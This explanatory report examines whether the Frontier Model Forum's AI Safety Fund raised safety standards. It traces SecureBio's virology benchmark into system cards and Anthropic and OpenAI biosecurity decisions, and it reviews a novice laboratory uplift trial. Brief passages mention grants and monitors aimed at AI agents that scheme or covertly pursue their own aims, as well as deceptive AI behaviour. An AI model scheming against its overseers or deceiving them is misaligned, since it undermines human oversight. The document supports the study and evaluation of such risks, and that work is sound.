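# Raising frontier AI safety and security standards through funded external research

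## The claim and what would have to be true

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, and since 2023 some have also paid outsiders to study the same dangers. On 25 October 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent AI safety research, partly funded by philanthropists. They announced it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that July.

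The companies' reason is that more funding for new ways of testing models "will help raise safety and security standards", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The funding would also give industry, governments and civil society insight into the controls they need. The companies named no measure for checking this later. The Forum's first year-end review, *Year in Review*, uses "can help" instead of "will help", which is easier to defend and harder to test.

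The companies also presented the fund as partly fulfilling an earlier promise. On 21 July 2023, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), seven US companies agreed to voluntary commitments brokered by President Biden's administration. All four of the fund's founders were among them. The Forum described one of the commitments as a pledge to facilitate third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities, and called the fund an important part of fulfilling it. This wording is close to the White House's summary that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

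The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is narrower. The companies promise bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or else to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. The text does not mention research grants, which pay in advance for work that may find nothing, whereas a bounty pays for a flaw that somebody has found. The fund mainly supports new tests and new methods of red teaming (deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour or weaknesses). That work fits better under a different commitment, in which the companies promised external red teaming and more research on how to do it. So a company could give generously to the fund and still not have the bounty scheme it had promised.

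Many companies that signed the White House voluntary commitments apparently had no bounty program. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score for third-party reporting was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, but a company has little reason to keep a bounty secret, since it works only if outsiders know about it. Nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

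### What counts as a standard

External research is research on a company's models or practices by people the company does not employ, regardless of who funds it. A university chemist who buys painkillers from a shop and measures the dose in each tablet is doing external research on the manufacturer, even if a drug industry association paid for the equipment.

A standard is a practice that people expect developers to follow, whether the expectation comes from habit, published company policy, industry guidance or law. The definition has to be broad because frontier AI has few formal standards of its own. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that existing international standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems, built for a limited range of tasks. They add that some emerging frontier safety practices fit badly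 with established risk management, or may even undermine it. An assessment of whether standards have risen therefore has to cover company policies and industry guidance as well as the formal standards that standards bodies publish.

A safety standard is meant to stop a model from causing harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. One example is a rule that a developer can't sell a model until someone has tested whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. A security standard protects models, and the systems that hold them, from theft and tampering. The main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. The White House text makes the same distinction, though imperfectly, since its commitment on third-party discovery is listed under security but covers "unsafe behaviors", which are a safety matter.

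### From a grant to a common practice

Funding outside researchers raises standards across an industry only if five things are true. Developers must produce too little public knowledge about risk on their own. Outside researchers must have something to add, and a lack of money must be what holds them back. Their findings must reach people who can act on them, and when one company changes its practices, the others must do the same.

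The textbook argument for underinvestment is that a company bears the full cost of research but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a test costs $1 million to devise and prevents $5 million in harm to society. A company that recovers a tenth of that benefit would spend $1 million to get back $500,000, so it has no financial reason to devise the test, even though society as a whole would gain $4 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to exploratory safety research, where the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others, and notes that it is also the standard case for public research grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, adds that many of the possible harms fall on third parties, which further weakens the incentive to invest.

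Competition can affect companies' safety investment differently. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides the underlying model and several rivals build products on it. The rivals generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it isn't paid for the full benefit. If the model is right, the shortfall is most likely at companies like those that set up the fund. Commercial incentives may also keep companies from thoroughly studying, or publicising, results that could hurt their products, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). These arguments are based on incentives, not on measurements of the shortfall. If a company would have done the work anyway, a grant only changes who pays for it.

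*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outsiders. Outsiders widen the range of expertise and are less prone to groupthink, the habit in close teams of suppressing doubts. They also have no launch date to meet, whereas a developer's own safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders who work with several companies can spread good practices among them. Some evidence supports the point about expertise. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But most outsiders do not get access that early, and their skill is of limited use if they can examine only the finished product.

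Even a well-funded project can fail before it produces any findings if it lacks access to the systems it needs to study. A grant can pay for salaries, computing time and perhaps a laboratory, but not for a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, or for access to the more capable systems that leading companies keep for internal use. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who do grant more access usually do so by individual contract, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. By September 2026 the situation had improved only slightly. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators had still not had access to developers' live internal systems.

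Findings can also be withheld, by governments as well as companies. In late 2024 outside researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise linked to NIST, the US government's standards agency, and wrote up the weaknesses they had exploited. The finished report was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays what several people familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED, that the report was held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was not published, but did not confirm the motive.

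Publishing research does not guarantee that developers will adopt it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that documented abuse of AI systems has not led to proportionate investment in safeguards for models already in use. A developer may read a paper, agree with it and still decide that the fix costs too much, particularly if its rivals have not made the same fix. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

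The same pressure affects the last step, in which one company's practice becomes everyone's. The clearest example of a practice that spread is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each one triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. It also records that Anthropic reversed its original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) issued a third version of its framework in February 2026, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially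 unsafe model if somebody else had released one first. A company can drop a practice that rests on its policy alone, but a practice written into law can outlast such a change.

### Three routes for a finding

Researchers can take a finding straight to developers by privately reporting a flaw or publishing a test that any company can run. Private reports are quick and let a company fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, but they leave little for anyone else to trace. In 2023 the Forum said it was developing a process for companies to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, along with the remedies. A published test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Developers may then include the results in a system card, the report they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

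Governments are slower to act, but their rules bind more companies. A finding may reach them in a briefing and end up in an official standard or a statute. Outside evaluation is already in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Officials face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may write a useless or harmful rule, and if they wait for better evidence, the public may be exposed in the meantime. External research is meant to ease this dilemma by producing good evidence sooner.

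Civil society, meaning campaign groups, journalists and the interested public, cannot change a model, but it can use publications, ratings and press coverage to embarrass the people who can. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an index that ranks technology companies on how they respect users' rights. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents and interviewed, among others, representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements information they could readily use. The press can also publicise findings that another route failed to make public, as WIRED did with the unpublished red-teaming work some months after the report should have appeared.

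### Five tests of influence

Uptake is a documented use of a finding by a developer, a government or a civil society group. It is easy to claim, but five tests help to distinguish influence from coincidence.

The timing test is whether the uptake came after the finding. It eliminates many mistaken claims of influence, but passing it proves very little, since in a field that moves this fast almost any change follows some finding. The citation test is whether the adopter names the research. A citation is better evidence than a date, although a company may cite a paper that didn't influence it, and one that acted on a private report may have good reason to cite nothing. The decision test is harder to pass. It requires that somebody delayed a release, added a safeguard or rewrote a rule, and that there are grounds for thinking they would otherwise have done something else.

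The comparison test depends on what happened where the research did not reach, which is hard to establish, as Wang and colleagues show. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% across all the White House commitments, and the ten outside it averaged 40.7%. Forum membership may not explain this gap, because all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, and companies that join safety bodies and sign early may already have been doing more. The scoring also slightly favours members, because companies got credit on one of the 30 indicators, on sharing information about risks, largely for belonging to the Forum. That accounts for at most 3.3 of the 33.7 points between the groups. The rest of the gap is real, but the scores don't show what caused it.

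The last test is whether the change is still in place a year or two later, after a new model, a new competitor or a new government. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether these measures work in the long term.

A developer can cite a finding without changing any decision because of it, as an invented case shows. In March a university team publishes 200 requests for dangerous drug recipes, written in Welsh. A chatbot from a company called Larkfield refuses nearly all of them in English but answers 60 in Welsh. In June Larkfield releases its next model, and the system card cites the team's paper and reports a score of 55. The paper passes the timing test and the citation test, and the team can fairly write in its next grant application that a frontier developer uses its work. But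 Larkfield had settled the release date and the filters in January, and it changed neither after running the Welsh test in May. Someone who read only the system card couldn't know this. If Larkfield had delayed the release by two weeks to retrain its filters on Welsh, the paper would have passed the decision test as well. The next question would then be whether companies that had never read the paper were fixing the same problem at the same time.

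## The AI Safety Fund and the virology test it paid for

The four companies named it the AI Safety Fund. The investor Jaan Tallinn, former Google head Eric Schmidt and two foundations also contributed. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, agreed to run it. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first open call came nearly thirteen months later.

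In the meantime, the fund approached researchers itself. In April 2024 it announced a first round of grants for new ways of testing what frontier models can do, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It would pay only for research on models already in public use. It promised to name the recipients in July and publish their results on its website, but according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, it named them in November. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

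That same month the fund held its first open competition, with calls on biosecurity (preventing the misuse of biology), cybersecurity and other subjects. The biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. Reviewers were to consider how readily the results could be put into practice, and applicants had to justify any plan to restrict access to their work. The call was open from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

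On 11 December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named eleven grantees, chosen from more than 100 applicants, who shared just over $5 million. The announcement came 388 days after the call opened and 325 days after it closed, which is nearly as long as the longest project the fund would support. Anthropic and OpenAI had already introduced stricter safeguards against biological misuse, in May and July 2025 respectively, so research funded in the second round could not have informed either decision.

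Part of the delay arose because Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, but it's unclear how much is left. The Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million and the two rounds at about $9.2 million, which would leave about $2.8 million before running costs, but the director's letter in the same report gives the amount already allocated as more than $10 million.

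### A change of manager

Meridian's job was to keep the donors out of project selection. According to the November 2024 call, the fund was independent of its funders, and critical views of them would not rule out a grant. Grantees now answer to the Forum, even if they find something alarming in a donor's model. The Forum can't offer the same separation, because all four of the fund's corporate donors have a seat on its board. The annual report lists the board as six senior employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

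This arrangement is weaker, but it isn't evidence of interference. Some of the second-round projects could well embarrass a donor. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or covertly pursue their own aims. But outsiders can't tell what the Forum turned down. The Forum mentions a rigorous review process in its announcement but doesn't name the reviewers, and applicants submitted their proposals while Meridian was still in charge.

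A surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund's notice about the change presents the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers as an advantage. The connection probably does help get results to developers. But the Forum was already distributing the fund's best-known product to them in May 2025, a month before Meridian announced its closure. Another outside manager could presumably have kept the fund at a distance from developers while the Forum continued to share results with them.

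### How SecureBio built the test

That product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with a photograph, and the test-taker must identify what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio chose this format because solving such problems takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues and seldom write down.

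SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, finding many of them at a professional conference. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. SecureBio then discarded any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. The test excludes general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

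To measure human performance, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest. With access to the internet, they averaged 22.1%. The scoring is strict, so this result is better than it sounds. In the version of the test that developers usually compare with this figure, each question presents several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a virologist judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

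The answer key also has limits, because each answer records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio thinks models are surprisingly good at finding the consensus view, while individual experts are worse at it than expected. Comparing models with groups of experts might therefore be fairer than comparing them with individuals. In March 2025 another funder paid SecureBio $37,000 to measure how groups perform, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025). SecureBio also noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. As models improve, it gets harder to tell whether the model or the experts are wrong in such cases.

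Sources differ on how many questions the test contains. SecureBio still gave the total as 322 in April 2026. The developer Reflection uses a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, and reports an expert average of 21.1% (Reflection Team, 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report*). The other 107 work without an image, six more than in SecureBio's original count, so someone must have done more than delete questions, perhaps reclassifying or rewriting a few. An edited later version would account for all these numbers, but neither organisation seems to have explained the difference. Until one does, scores on the two versions are only roughly comparable.

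### Models against virologists

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The fund announced its first grants two months later. Models had passed the experts before SecureBio finished a test that could show it, and they have kept improving since.

| Model | Date of release or test | Score on VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
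| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Early 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | about 54% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Biological weapons development* on the tracking site TakeOverBench. The others come from SecureBio, most recently its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Small gaps between models may reflect differences in how the testers ran the models. The models' lead over the virologists is clearer. On questions in the virologists' own fields, o3 did better than 94% of them. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better than all of them.

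Whether the test is saturated depends on its purpose. Anthropic called it saturated in May 2025, because a test meant to rule out danger can't do so once a model outscores the experts. A month later, Ho and Berg did not count it as saturated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, because no model was near full marks. At 54%, the test can still show that one model is better than another, which helps track progress but doesn't tell a company whether the model is safe to release.

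Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than the other two biology benchmarks that developers most often reported. One of those tests general laboratory research, partly by inserting artificial errors into published protocols, and the other mostly resembles a science quiz. Even so, they argued that a model that scores badly on such tests probably adds little to the risk, but that a high score leaves it unclear whether the model would help someone who lacks the equipment, materials and practice.

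### From a score to a system card

Developers adopted the test. Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results in their joint system card in May 2025, using the experts' score of 22.1% as its threshold. It noted that major developers were sharing the test through the Frontier Model Forum. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or safety frameworks. Mueller and Donoughe run SecureBio's AI work, so they have an interest in showing wide adoption, and their list covers all of SecureBio's tests, not just VCT.

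xAI's inclusion is informative because in June 2025 Ho and Berg had found no public sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested for biological risk at all. Within eight months xAI was citing SecureBio. This change passes the timing and citation tests, although regulation or competitors' habits could also have prompted it. In November 2026 Reflection used the text-only questions on Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). Developers of such models have particular reason to test early, because they can't take back copies that people already have.

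Besides reporting a score, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with the biological content filters switched off, and similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio chose its own methods. The fund would not have paid for research on unreleased models, so this access came through a direct relationship with OpenAI. By then, VCT was one of about a dozen measures. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stopped 66% of high-risk requests after its limited release, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

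The test also reached governments and the public. Mueller and Donoughe report that it came up throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology, and that TIME covered the test. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard, so outsiders can compare developers without relying on the developers' own reports.

Some of SecureBio's other work appears to have changed the models themselves. It supplied lists of dangerous biological topics that developers used to filter training data, and Mueller and Donoughe write that these lists directly informed the design of several frontier models, which they don't name. The fund can claim to have helped start the virology test, but it may have had no part in this other work. SecureBio has other supporters, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has recommended $4 million over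 three years for its general costs. It has also received several grants from the Forum and licenses its tests to developers.

### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how the company added software that monitors requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow range of weapons-related material, offered bounties to people who could defeat it, and tightened the security of the model weights. Anthropic took these steps because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed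 them.

VCT can't have decided which models got ASL-3, because three models passed the threshold on VCT and Anthropic applied the stricter protections only to Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier under the ordinary protections, had also scored above the experts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above them too, and it was released together with Opus 4 without ASL-3.

Other tests did show a difference between Opus 4 and other Claude models. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, while the groups that also had a version of Claude without safeguards scored 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.53. This was below 2.8, the level up to which the company considered the risk acceptable, but Anthropic judged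 it too close to that limit. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

SecureBio did contribute to this evidence through a different set of tests. With Deloitte and Signature Science, it had helped develop two long virology exercises in which a model works through many steps by itself. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that ASL-3 was necessary. Opus 4 scored 83% on one exercise and 72% on the other, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. These exercises come closest to passing the decision test of anything SecureBio made, but there is no public evidence that the fund paid for them.

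That September, Anthropic also used VCT to help explain a decision it had already made on other grounds. The first evidence it offered sceptics in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) was a chart of Claude's rising scores on the test. Anthropic then told readers that a quiz is not enough and discussed its trials with people.

OpenAI's decision followed a similar pattern. Under its rules, the company rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. In June 2025, as BGR reported, OpenAI still rated o3 below High, although o3 had beaten nearly all of SecureBio's virologists. The following month, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High, a first for an OpenAI product (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company did this as a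 precaution and acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the new system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities, so its scores don't explain the change. If a VCT score had been enough, OpenAI would have acted in April, when it released o3. Repeated results above the level of human experts may still have made caution easier to defend inside both companies. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in acting, because the available tests made the danger plausible without proving it.

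OpenAI's change has at least lasted. The company also classified GPT-5's main reasoning model as High, according to its *GPT-5 system card*, and was still applying that classification to new models more than a year after ChatGPT agent, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. By the last of the five tests, this is a real rise in a safety standard, though on the public evidence, VCT played at most a supporting role in it.

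### A standard for reporting the tests

Developers publish so little about how test results affect their decisions that it is hard to say more. Ho and Berg struggled even with Anthropic, which had published the most. One of Anthropic's thresholds for serious risk in the planning trial was a fivefold improvement. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, and Anthropic had not stated whether a score could exceed 100%. It also gave an alternative threshold that avoids this problem. Disclosing the range of a scoring scale would not help a terrorist, though some secrecy does protect the public.

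*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy, a checklist of what a developer should disclose when it reports results from a chemical or biological benchmark. Its eight authors, two of them at SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer would state how many questions the test has, which model version it examined, which safeguards were active, and how human experts scored. It would also say in advance which results would count as dangerous or reassuring. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer would show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

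Several items on the list would make the decision test much easier to apply. Developers would have to link their conclusions to specific results, describe notable disagreements about what those results meant, and state how long they had to interpret them before release. In the invented Larkfield case, that last item would have exposed the company, which ran the Welsh test in May after settling the release date in January.

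STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow every item and still use a poor test. Its first version covers benchmarks in full but offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people, the kind of evidence that helped distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. McCaslin and colleagues also intended outsiders to use the checklist to grade system cards, which gives companies some reason to follow it even though nobody can enforce it.

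### The bacterial benchmark

The fund also paid for a benchmark on bacteria. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, wrote about 1,000 prompts, organised by the stages of an attack, so that developers could see where a model is most dangerous and concentrate safeguards there. The work was complete by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, but the Forum was withholding the prompts and papers until a review of whether publishing them would be hazardous. In December the annual report still described them as forthcoming.

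The first paper, by Ackerman and colleagues, came out that month and has since been cited, for example in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that act as biological researchers, called the bacterial framework an important step towards realistic testing but criticised it for lacking a scale for how serious a response is. For its own comparison, the study used WMDP, the older public benchmark that Ho and Berg had likened to a science quiz, because it was the most standard.

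No known system card reports a score on the bacterial benchmark. The two tests came from the same fund at about the same time, so the difference in their uptake probably reflects availability more than funding. SecureBio let safety teams, regulators and academic researchers use VCT as soon as it was finished, and it had a striking result to announce. The caution over the bacterial prompts may be entirely right, but it means that few developers can run the test, so the test will rarely change what they do.

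One developer, Amazon, did hire Nemesys directly, separately from the fund's benchmark. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), the consultancy gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three specialists score each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the specialists thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for someone to cross Amazon's danger threshold. Amazon's decision to hire Nemesys suggests that a grant can lead to influence by building up a team that companies later use, although Nemesys may have had the expertise before the grant.

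### The other grantees

Little is publicly known about what the rest of the first round produced. The fund had promised to put results on its website. The Forum's annual report describes the 12 grants in general terms, as work on biological tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive AI behaviour, and presents results from two, VCT and the bacterial benchmark. Papers that credit the fund are hard to find. The other ten groups may have published without crediting it or shared their findings privately with developers, but no documented use of their work has turned up.

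It is too early to judge the second round, because the Forum made those awards in November 2025 for projects of up to a year, and the longest are only now ending. SecureBio and Nemesys both received money again. SecureBio's new project concerns AI agents that could carry out tasks leading to large-scale harm. SecureBio has since published related results in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, in which every model tested did better than the median expert on all three tasks. But SecureBio had built that benchmark by the end of 2025, so most of the work probably came before the grant. Nemesys is working on another benchmark and an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Morgan State University is running an uplift study in cybersecurity.

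## A trial of whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory

A model can outscore virologists on written questions and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The questions in VCT are written in expert language, with the relevant details already selected. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and then carry it out by hand. Until recently, the few public studies that tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

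In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a much larger trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. After everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots, a random draw gave 76 of them access to only the internet and the other 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

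The five tasks imitated reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could read online forums but not post on them, so they could not ask outsiders for help.

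The team registered its main measure before participants started, and its full statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. These precautions make it hard to pick the most favourable comparison after seeing the results. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but it still did not know who was in which group.

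### Four successes against five

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference at all, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

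| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture against 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

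Nine completions are too few to support firm conclusions. Two more in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The team had expected far more people to finish. When it decided how many to recruit, it assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. For DNA assembly alone, it assumed 58.5% and 85.5%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

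The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, accounting for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They ran this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result would have been with more completions. It still gives fairly good grounds for doubting that mid-2025 models made novices several times more successful at this kind of work, though it is too imprecise to show whether the models helped modestly or not at all.

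The results look better for AI when broken down by step. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. The 22 comparisons overlap heavily, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. But it suggests that AI helped people get started, and someone with more than eight weeks might have gone on to succeed.

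### The funders' role

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The paper credits the Forum itself, not its AI Safety Fund. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the cost at $1.9 million, nearly six times the AI Safety Fund's average first-round grant. The same author considered skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial had taken four people more than a year.

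The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the trial's ten-member advisory board. The Forum's was Chris Meserole, its executive director. According to Hong and colleagues, the team consulted funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial. The board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication, so the companies' own association had a say, as one member of ten, in whether the result was published.

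Staff at six AI companies, all Forum members, helped design and run the trial. Participants used models without safety classifiers (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests), and the team presumably needed the developers' cooperation, not just a grant, to arrange this. Registration and blinding make it hard for a funder to influence the results, but they offer less protection against influence over the choice of research question.

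### Better answers on a computer

A study published the same month as the trial seemed to contradict it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. Most of the authors worked at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI.

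Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22% for virologists. However, the virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

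Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. In the computer study, a model could do the difficult part, and a novice who copied its answer got the mark. Models working alone often beat novices who had their help, so people sometimes made the answers worse. In the laboratory, a participant who had the answer still needed to produce a sample that passed inspection.

The core tasks also formed a chain. The AI group's success rate in cell culture was a quarter higher than the other group's. All else being equal, a similar proportional increase in the number who completed all three tasks would have been about one person.

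The other resources people have probably matter too, and a chatbot's advantage may shrink when people have time and good sources. The one benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI was a long virology exercise for which they gave everyone the key scientific paper. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. In the laboratory trial nobody received such a paper, but the internet-only group had eight weeks to find one and could use YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single model.

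### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

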